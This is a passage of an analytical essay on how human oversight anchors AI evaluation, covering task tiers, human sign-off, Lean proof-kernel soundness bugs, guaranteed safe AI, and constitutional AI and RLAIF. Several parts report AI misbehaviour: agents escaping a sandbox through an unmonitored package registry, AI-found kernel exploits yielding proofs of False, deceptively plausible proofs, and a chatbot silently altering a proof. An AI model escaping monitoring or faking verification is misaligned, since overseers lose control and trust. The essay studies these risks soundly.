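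The main objection to the argument from authority is that it establishes who decides what counts as a good answer, but not who best measures whether an answer is good. A bank manager can set the policy on tone and still mark her staff's answers poorly because she is tired by the fiftieth one. The bank would then do well to have a model mark the answers and the manager judge the cases that her policy doesn't settle.

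The amount of human work premise 5 demands depends on how often such cases arise. If a written policy settled everything in advance, a single afternoon of human work could be the end point of a chain that ran for years. But the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study discovered what they wanted only by marking outputs. If that is typical, people have to keep exercising authority as new kinds of answer appear.

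### Five kinds of task

Li and colleagues turn these distinctions into a table of tasks. They grade each task high, medium or low on how easily someone can verify the output, how long the chain of steps is and how irreversible the effects are, how open the goal is to dispute, and how much formal accountability the decision carries. The combinations of grades give five tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Where outside information or human judgment enters |
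|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, compiling code, reconciling payments | People review the specification and the checking program beforehand; checks during the run can fall to almost none |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommendation, classification, content triage | Continuous monitoring, with periodic audits of samples |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Long-running agents, autonomous driving | Checkpoints spaced by the formula, checks before irreversible actions, people for exceptions and automatic safeguards where events move too fast for them |
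| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, product definition, policy goals | The principal sets and revises the goal; AI analyses and advises |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, judicial decisions, release of safety-critical engineering | A person signs where the rules require someone answerable |

In tier 1, human checks at run time can nearly disappear. The payments a program reconciles either balance or don't, so a person watching it adds little. The risk is then that the specification doesn't capture what the principal wanted. In tier 2, a person or a trusted record still has to supply correct labels from time to time, because the right label for the same input can change. For example, "£25" becomes the wrong answer for the bank's fee on the day the fee rises.

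Only tiers 4 and 5 need people because of their standing. In the other tiers, people are involved because they currently know or notice something useful, and validated machines can take over more of that work. The grades are qualitative, as the paper acknowledges, so two teams could place the same task in different tiers. One task can also fall into several tiers. For a coding agent, compilation belongs to tier 1, a long series of edits to tier 3, and an unresolved choice about what the product should do to tier 4.

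### When a sign-off is only a formality

A person at the end of the chain may contribute nothing. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* warns that badly organised human involvement is "expensive theater". Li and colleagues agree and count a sign-off as real only if the signer has the evidence, time and power to override or stop the system; otherwise, the signer mostly serves to take the blame.

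Proposition 1 applies to the signer too. An overseer who sees only the agent's account of its work is another monitor of the same record. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what happens in it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so has no chance to catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. It recommends measuring how often overseers detect errors and how well they intervene, instead of checking whether there is an approval button.

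Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Hyrax relays the results of a test in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and an automatic classifier caught 89%. The human rate fell from roughly 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so an independent test would carry more weight.

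In the checkpoint formula, lowering q from 0.99 to 0.136 raises the bound on the risk of a checkpoint failure over 100 steps from 3.83% to 98.7%. The classifier's 0.89 gives a bound of about 36%. This is only a rough illustration, since blocking a dangerous command is a different task from repairing a faulty segment of work. Still, it shows that 0.99 is an ambitious figure for a human checkpoint, and Li and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

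The same users rejected 39% of the agent's *plans*, according to Hyrax. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, or perhaps judging a plan draws on their knowledge of what they want, which the agent lacks. Either explanation would favour putting human effort into goals and leaving most routine checks to machines.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve each one without losing the benefit of having the agent, and a monthly summary would be too coarse to reveal a breach of confidence. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, listing rules, values and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. They distinguish an overseer who carries out this role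 from one who holds it only on paper.

Their scheme has a person exercise authority repeatedly, but it doesn't ensure that she has the information she needs. The group leader inspects logs and the agent's own justifications, so she could approve a record that looks the same whether or not the agent betrayed a confidence. She would need to compare it with something else, such as the messages her correspondents actually received. Chin and colleagues add that AI can also distort how people set goals, because people who have used AI tools for a long time may come to defer to them, and a bad strategic goal can take years to become apparent. In that case, the human standard at the end of the chain would be partly a product of the systems it is meant to govern.

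## The view that the chain can end in a small proof checker

Proof checking belongs to the first of Li and colleagues' tiers, where people have almost nothing to do while the system runs. It is also the best case for rejecting premise 5. On this view, a chain can end in a proof checker, and the person or AI that wrote the proofs needs no validation.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a language that a computer can check. Two widely used ones are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). An author states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a component called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

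Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number. In the proof, the two numbers are 2k and 2m, and their sum is 2(k + m) by the distributive law, so the sum is twice the whole number k + m. The kernel checks that k + m is a whole number and that the law yields exactly this equation. It plays no part in finding k + m, and its verdict would be the same whether a student found it or a language model did after a thousand wrong guesses.

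The bank had to ask how often its judge model was right, but nobody has to ask that about the author of a formal proof, because a program called the kernel checks the proof. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, a reader can trust a verified proof to the extent that the kernel's code is correct.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain why this works so well for theorems. One proof is enough to show that a statement is provable, and a proof is a finite object that anyone can check. Showing that no proof exists means ruling out infinitely many candidates, so no list of failed attempts can settle it. They prove that a better AI doesn't remove this asymmetry, because a search with any computable rule for giving up will abandon infinitely many statements that do have proofs.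 So a kernel's acceptance is good evidence even when the prover is unreliable, but an AI's failure to find a proof establishes very little.

Peano Lab's course page *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares two standard ways to keep the trusted part of a proof assistant small. One is the LCF design, named after a system that Robin Milner's group developed in the 1970s. In this design, theorems have a special data type, and only a few trusted functions can create values of that type. Code that searches for proofs can be long and carelessly written, because it can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions.

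In the proof-term design, the search code writes the proof out in full, and a separate checker then checks it. Systems that work this way can meet the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small, independent program be able to check every proof. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath project in the late 1960s. Lean and Rocq broadly follow this design.

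Anyone who distrusts the official kernel can check a written-out proof with another one. Lean (2026) lists its reference kernel, in C++, alongside independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself, and runs a public site where people can submit more. One of these, kiota, rechecked mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 36.8 minutes, according to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*. It did not accept a test file on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that it should have accepted, but this is a safer error for a checker than accepting an invalid proof.

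### Trusting the checker

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees anything about a system in use, none of which the proof itself can establish. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the axioms must be consistent, the definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the formal model must match the deployed system. Proofs in pure mathematics also need the first three.

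Lean's kernel failed the condition on checkers in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether repeating a simple rule takes every positive whole number to 1, and the official kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped some of their parameters without checking them, so a meaningless expression could hide there. Only a program that sent its definitions straight to the kernel could exploit this, because Lean's ordinary interface caught the error. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

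The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let the hidden expression through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had ported that part of the code.

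Independent kernels protect well against accidents, since two different bugs are unlikely to affect the same honest proof. They protect less well against a capable AI searching for a false proof, because it can look for one bug in each kernel and combine them. The developers still consider the second kernel worthwhile, since the exploit needed two bugs instead of one, and the Lean (2026) release notes advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date too.

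This was one of several such bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Lean (2026) reports that exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. According to Kang and Kim, a later release fixed three more that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two proofs of False. AI systems are now finding flaws in the checker that is supposed to make it unnecessary to trust AI systems, which strengthens the checker if the people running the AI report the flaws.

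A kernel bug is also easier to recover from than a bad human marker. An advisory on Openwall (2026) tells organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs on the repaired kernel. At kiota's speed, rechecking a library the size of mathlib would take less than an hour. If the bank learned that one of its staff had misunderstood the fee schedule, somebody would have to re-mark that person's share of the 300 answers by hand.

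Proof checkers outside mathematics have had worse problems. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system after a verifier establishes that they are safe. Under a scheme called BCF, users can help the verifier by supplying proofs, which go to a checker inside the operating system. *Keel* (2026), which presents a formally verified replacement for this checker, found that the old checker did not check 7.2% of the proof steps in BCF's own test files. The old checker also accepted an invalid rule for rewriting formulas, which was discovered when an attempt to prove the rule correct failed. A forged proof of 13 steps could use that rule to derive a falsehood and so "prove" whatever an attacker wanted. A Linux system accepted forged proofs with the old checker but rejected them with Keel.

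Users can also enlarge the trusted part without meaning to. Lean has a command, native_decide, that runs compiled code and accepts the result as true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this extends trust from the kernel to the whole compiler, whose known bugs have yielded proofs of False. It recommends comparator, a tool that forbids such commands and allows only a conservative set of axioms. Even with the kernel intact, other parts of Lean can mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines that exploited a bug in a function for cutting up strings of text, so that Lean marked them as a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

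Users also have to trust the compiler that turns the kernel's source code into a running program. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserted a back door whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a new compiler from clean source code, it also gave the new compiler this behavior. Somebody could then read all the source code, find nothing wrong, and still have a back door in the login program.

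David A. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program then compiles the same source code. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compiling always gives the same output, the final program should match it bit for bit. A match is strong evidence against tampering, unless both compilers have been tampered with in the same way. Running several kernels that use different compilers and processors gives similar protection against an ordinary fault in any one of them. In both cases, trust rests on agreement between unrelated components, so no single component has to be beyond doubt.

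The axioms are less of a worry than they may seem, at least for safety claims, which say that a program never misbehaves. A theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove a false claim of this kind unless the theory is inconsistent. If the program does misbehave on some input, running it on that input is a finite calculation that the theory can reproduce, so the theory would also prove that the program misbehaves. As Kang and Kim note, it would then contradict itself.

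The theory's consistency is harder to establish. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then that theory's consistency is in question, and the regress returns in pure mathematics. Li and colleagues describe how Turing studied this series of theories. He added to a theory the statement that it is consistent, which gives a stronger theory, and repeated the step. If he chose the steps well, every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property" became provable somewhere in the series. But no mechanical test can always identify the valid steps, and Turing called the ability to recognise them *intuition*. In practice, mathematicians stop near the beginning of the series and accept standard axioms, partly because long use has not turned up a contradiction.

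### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the bank wants a proof that its software never lets a withdrawal take a basic account below zero. A programmer represents balances as natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so subtraction stops at zero and 20 − 50 equals 0. The programmer states the theorem that for any balance b and withdrawal w, b − w is at least 0. The kernel accepts a one-line proof, because every natural number is at least 0. The theorem is true, but the software could still let a customer with £20 withdraw £50.

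The same choice can also make a theorem empty. Suppose the programmer adds a theorem that for every balance below zero, the overdraft fee is £25. No natural number is below zero, so any claim about all such balances is logically true. The kernel would be correct to accept this theorem, but it would also be correct to accept one that sets the fee at £35, so the bank would learn nothing about its software from either.

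Mistakes like this may be deliberate. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that an AI could make a proof look believable by exploiting quirks of Lean, perhaps just by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he said this had been rare. He also advised being suspicious of extra axioms, saying that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Comparator can catch unwanted axioms automatically, but it can't detect that natural numbers were the wrong way for the bank to represent money.

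So people have to judge the specification instead of the proof. That can save a great deal of work, since the bank's theorem is one line long however long its proof is. But a reader has to understand the definitions as well as the theorem, and the error in this example is in the definition of subtraction. Trying the definitions on a case with an obvious answer takes little effort, and evaluating 20 − 50 in Lean would have exposed the problem.

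Mathematicians also rely on one another to find such errors. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a shared collection of conjectures stated in Lean, whose contributors have to link each statement to the paper, website or book it came from. The project invites people to fix statements that don't match their source, which is ordinary peer review applied to a much shorter text.

AI systems increasingly do the translation into Lean too, a task called autoformalisation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why a valid Lean proof may not mean that the original argument is correct. They gave a chatbot a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate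 the proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof that instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives by assuming control over four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem assumes control over five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

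How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can rely on the formal statement and the kernel, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives cannot rely on either. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, and their examples show that mistranslation happens but not how often.

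### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs and that OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data".

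The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others. A kernel would reject a step that depends on the wrong sign. But an AI translating the argument might have corrected the sign without mentioning it, as the chatbot did with the factors, leaving the error in the printed manuscript.

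In August, OpenAI had released ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and proofs. The October release was far larger, and much less of it came with Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who was concerned about the part without Lean proofs, told Scientific American that he expected most of the release to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

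People still have to decide which results are worth knowing. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven of interest and only one with a Lean proof. He expected acceptance to take time. Even where Lean proofs exist, somebody has to read the statements, and Kang and Kim report that OpenAI's catalogue of formalisations lists its own review status as unchecked.

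Outsiders have little to go on when a proof isn't public, as with OpenAI's later announcement on Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. For everyone else, the chain of trust ends in the committee's judgment, and Hindustan Times reports that the committee itself still wanted to be convinced.

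### Beyond mathematics

A proof checker is more useful if people can formally state other things they care about, and software is the natural place to start. A claim that a program is safe covers every possible input and every length of run, so it has the same form as the claim that no proof exists. No list of passed tests can settle every case. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state it can reach, but n bits of memory have 2ⁿ states, which is far too many to check for a machine with billions of bits.

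A proof can cover every case without checking each one. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. Suppose the bank's payment program must never let an account fall more than £500 below zero. The invariant is that every balance is at or above −£500. This holds for a new account, and each step preserves it if the program refuses any withdrawal that would break it. By induction, it holds after any number of transactions.

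Researchers have applied this approach to real software, including compilers and operating systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. The work uncovered 13 bugs, including ten in the system's core, one in the formal model of the processor that served as the hardware specification, and one in the Lean version of that model. The Lean version evaluated both parts of "A and B" and kept their side effects, even when A was false and it should have skipped B. An agent noticed this while moving the proofs from Rocq to Lean. The processor's formal model contained a mistake even though people design processors to follow written rules.

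Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests other uses, such as verifying that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) caps a party's liability. He thinks these are easier than formalising research mathematics. That is plausible for the proofs, but his claim about security policies holds only "given certain assumptions", and an attacker will try to make those assumptions false. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that held its agents before the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents got out through a package registry that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover. A proof about a model of the sandbox that left out the registry would not have stopped them.

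The most ambitious version of the idea is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their framework has a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. An untrusted AI could do much of the work of finding the proof, as it does in mathematics. People would then have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI.

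But nobody knows how to write the specification or the world model for most of what matters. A world model for a medical AI would have to describe how patients respond to treatment and advice, and the specification would have to define harm. If the world model is wrong, the certificate is still valid but is no longer reliable evidence about the patients.

Supporters can reply that a guarantee against a few well-defined disasters would be valuable even if nobody can define harm in general. That seems right for an AI that controls a machine with known physical limits, but is much less clear for one that talks to people. The bank could formally require every fee its chatbot quotes to match the current schedule, if a program can reliably extract the fee from the answer. But it has no formula for whether an answer is too curt with a worried customer. The specification could require the judge model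 to approve the tone, and a proof checker could then confirm that no answer goes out without that approval, but the bank would still need to know whether the judge model can recognise a curt answer.

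## The view that a little human input can anchor much AI feedback

A bank has no formula for curtness, but it can tell a language model to prefer the answer that is less curt with a worried customer. AI developers use a similar method to train chatbots. People write some principles, a model applies them to a very large number of answers, and the developers use its judgments to train the next model. Supporters accept that the method ultimately depends on people, but claim that it needs very little human input.

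The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, also called a preference model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Even in RLHF, people judge only the pairs that train the reward model, which is itself an AI and scores every answer after that.

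### Training under a constitution

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution.

They began with a model that had learned from human feedback only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Asked how its answer is harmful, the model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Asked to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. Then they trained a model that had no previous training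 as an assistant on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For example, the fourth critique of an answer about stealing from a grocery store was that it might be too intense for young children, though no one had mentioned children. The first revision still removed most of the harm in nearly every case, and larger models did about as well without the critique. Chen and colleagues, however, cite evidence that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. They also cite a study of literary translation in which revision pulled drafts towards the reviser's own habits instead of fixing their errors. They add that self-correction is still somewhat useful when a model checks its work against explicit constraints. A ban on helping with break-ins is close to such a constraint, which may be why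 the method worked here.

In the second stage, the revised model wrote two answers to each prompt. A judge model read the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and picked an answer. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the judge's probabilities, so an answer it was 70% sure of counted as 0.7 of a vote. They trained a preference model on these probabilities and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

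They also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it chose. The judge became nearly certain of every choice, which made the chatbot more extreme, so they kept the judge's probabilities between 40% and 60%. This limit affected what the chatbot learned, but the principles don't mention it.

### Where people remained

The preference model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people made about 43% of the comparisons. The initial helpful model had also been trained on human feedback, and people wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop them.

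Crowdworkers also tested the models by chatting with them and choosing between two models' answers at each turn, which produced 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They found the constitution-trained models much less harmful than the RLHF models, with little loss of helpfulness.

This comparison wasn't quite fair to RLHF. The researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer, among equally harmless answers, the one that explained its objection over the one that dodged the question. The harmlessness labels behind the RLHF models came from an earlier period, when workers simply chose the more harmless answer, and Bai and colleagues think those labels rewarded evasion. So part of the gain may come from better instructions rather than a better judge. But the method also makes it easier to change the instructions, because researchers can edit a principle and have the model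 label everything again, whereas old human labels still reflect the old instructions.

The principles and the tests also have different roles in the regress argument. A principle specifies what the judge should look for, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are right, as premise 1 requires. Bai and colleagues tested that separately, on 438 pairs of answers that they had written and ranked themselves. The largest models did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. In Li and colleagues' terms, humans exercised authority over the goal through the 16 principles, and the 438 pairs and 18,409 crowdworker comparisons provided information about whether the training worked. The human input was small only for setting the goal.

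### Human and AI labels compared

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on AI preferences instead of human ones. Bai and colleagues mixed the two, so they couldn't say how AI labels alone compare with human labels on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained small PaLM 2 models in the same way on either human labels or labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model. They showed the larger model each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results to reduce its bias towards one position. Human evaluators then compared the trained models with each other and with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

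| Task | Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks weren't statistically significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

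The judge matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, against an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. This comparison probably favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues scored it only on pairs where the human had been confident. In dialogue, even the best prompts reached only 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. But even a fairly inaccurate judge can be useful for training. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on just 63% of summary pairs, yet people preferred the model trained on its feedback to the baseline 68% of the time. Training can average out a judge's mistakes if they are random.

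### When the errors don't average out

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this in two formulas. If R*(x) is the true quality of an answer x, a human score is R*(x) + ε, where ε is random and averages zero. An AI score is R*(x) + δ(x), where δ(x) is a fixed bias, such as a bonus for length. Suppose a short answer from the bank's chatbot deserves 7 and a long one deserves 6, but the judge adds 2 points for length. The judge ranks the long answer first, 8 to 7. One employee may also get the order wrong, but the average of many employees' scores will be close to 7 and 6. A million more scores from the judge would still favour the long answer, and the chatbot would learn to give needlessly long answers.

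The formula treats human raters too favorably, because their errors can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Still, a hundred people are less likely to share one bias than a hundred copies of the same AI judge.

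*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which AI feedback made a chatbot more harmless but sometimes less correct. The formula would predict this result for a judge that recognises a polite refusal more reliably than a wrong fact. The study suggested combining AI and human feedback.

Reward models also have biases before they see any preference data, because developers usually build them by retraining an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and recorded the score each model gave every possible one-word reply. Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement,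 such as "success", and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier experiment, one developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. The Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether more data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed, then stopped closing a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to close most of the gap, and even then these models differed from ones built on a third family, Qwen. The models were small, and the experiment covered only two kinds of value. One-word replies are also weak evidence of how a reward model would rank two paragraphs on overdrafts, though the researchers report earlier evidence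 that longer replies show the same pattern.

The ten models came from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Christian and colleagues note that models with similar scores there can still differ in this way, so a developer who picks a reward model by its score may unknowingly pick a set of values too. The finding casts doubt on the claim that a few principles can anchor a judge. If tens of thousands of comparisons can't erase what a model absorbed earlier, 16 sentences probably can't either, though the experiment didn't test principles in a prompt, which work differently from training.

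### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues combined human and AI feedback and saw no improvement over human feedback alone. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that mixing a few human comparisons into a large pool of AI ones doesn't generally correct the AI's bias and may reinforce it. With 1,000 human labels among 100,000 AI labels, the trained model mostly learns to agree with the AI. They propose having the AI judge the human-labelled pairs too, estimating its bias from where its labels differ from the human ones, and subtracting that estimate from the training objective. In their experiments, the results came close to those from training on human labels alone.

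*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which pairs of responses people should label. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. If the reward model's scores then strongly favour the response the label prefers, the label probably fits a clear pattern. If they barely favour it, or favour the other response, the pair is either hard or mislabelled. People check some of these pairs, and the cycle repeats. Xu and colleagues report that this matched full human labelling on two datasets with 6–7% of the human effort.

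The method looks for labels that don't fit the pattern, so it is weak against a consistent bias, which is itself a pattern. If the judge always prefers long answers, the reward model will quickly learn this preference and assign high confidence to the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a few high-confidence labels, fewer than 0.1% of the data. Such a small sample would expose a judge that got the task badly wrong, but could easily miss one that was wrong about a single kind of answer.

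### Judges trained by earlier judges

The AI judges in these studies learned their standards from text that people wrote and, in some cases, from human preference labels. A chatbot trained on one judge's feedback can then judge answers to train the next chatbot, and each generation is further removed from the original human preferences.

Suppose each new judge agrees with the previous one on 97% of pairs, and a developer checks each judge only against its predecessor. The developer will be satisfied every time, but the fifth successor could agree with the first judge on as few as 85% of pairs if a different 3% changed each time. If the changes were random, some would cancel out and agreement would be about 87%. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that feedback loops can reinforce a judge's biases over successive training cycles and make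 them harder to find.

A shorter version of the problem occurs within a single training run. The reward model learns from the chatbot's early answers, so as the chatbot changes, the reward model has to score answers unlike any it has seen. Lee and colleagues removed the reward model and had a language model score answers directly. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the chatbot began as the same model, and people preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time. That shows one round of self-training can help, but not what happens over several rounds.

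Bai and colleagues suggested updating the preference model with new AI feedback as the chatbot changes, which would automate the whole process. Later models would then be connected to people through old human comparisons, which help only with the kinds of answers that existed when people made them, and through the constitution, which stays the same but which each new judge may read a little differently. Only new human verdicts on new answers would reveal such differences, so the bank's staff would have to keep labeling answers for as long as the bank trains new judges.

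### What written principles settle

Bai and colleagues defend the constitution mainly on grounds of transparency. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, which often stay private. Even when developers publish them, nobody can feasibly read them all and work out what they teach a model. Anyone can read 16 principles in a few minutes and object to one of them. Developers can also revise the principles. When too much training made the chatbot preachy, and it answered hostile prompts by telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. Its answers seemed to improve, though the researchers didn't measure the change.

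The defence is strongest on the question of authority. A bank's customers or regulator can learn what its chatbot is supposed to do far more easily from a short public document than from a database of labels, and they can hold the developer to the document.

But applying a principle requires interpretation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which explains an early version of the principles for Claude, lists aims such as avoiding toxic or discriminatory answers. In this method, a language model, usually one closely related to the model in training, decides whether a blunt remark about a customer's spending is toxic. The bank could add a definition of "curt", but the definition would also need interpretation, so the regress would return.

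Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used for critique and revision, and found no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were, though more principles led to more varied answers. The lack of effect on harmlessness isn't surprising, since many of the principles were similar. But it does suggest that most of the model's idea of harm came from its earlier training, and that the principles mainly prompted it to use that idea.

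Rubrics leave the model less to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes their use as rewards in subjects where no program can check the answer. For a question about overdrafts, the bank's rubric might give a point for stating the £25 fee, another for saying when it applies, and another for telling the customer how to dispute it. Awarding these points requires much less judgment from the model than choosing the better of two answers. But somebody who knows the subject has to write criteria for each kind of question, which brings back much of the human work that the constitution saved.

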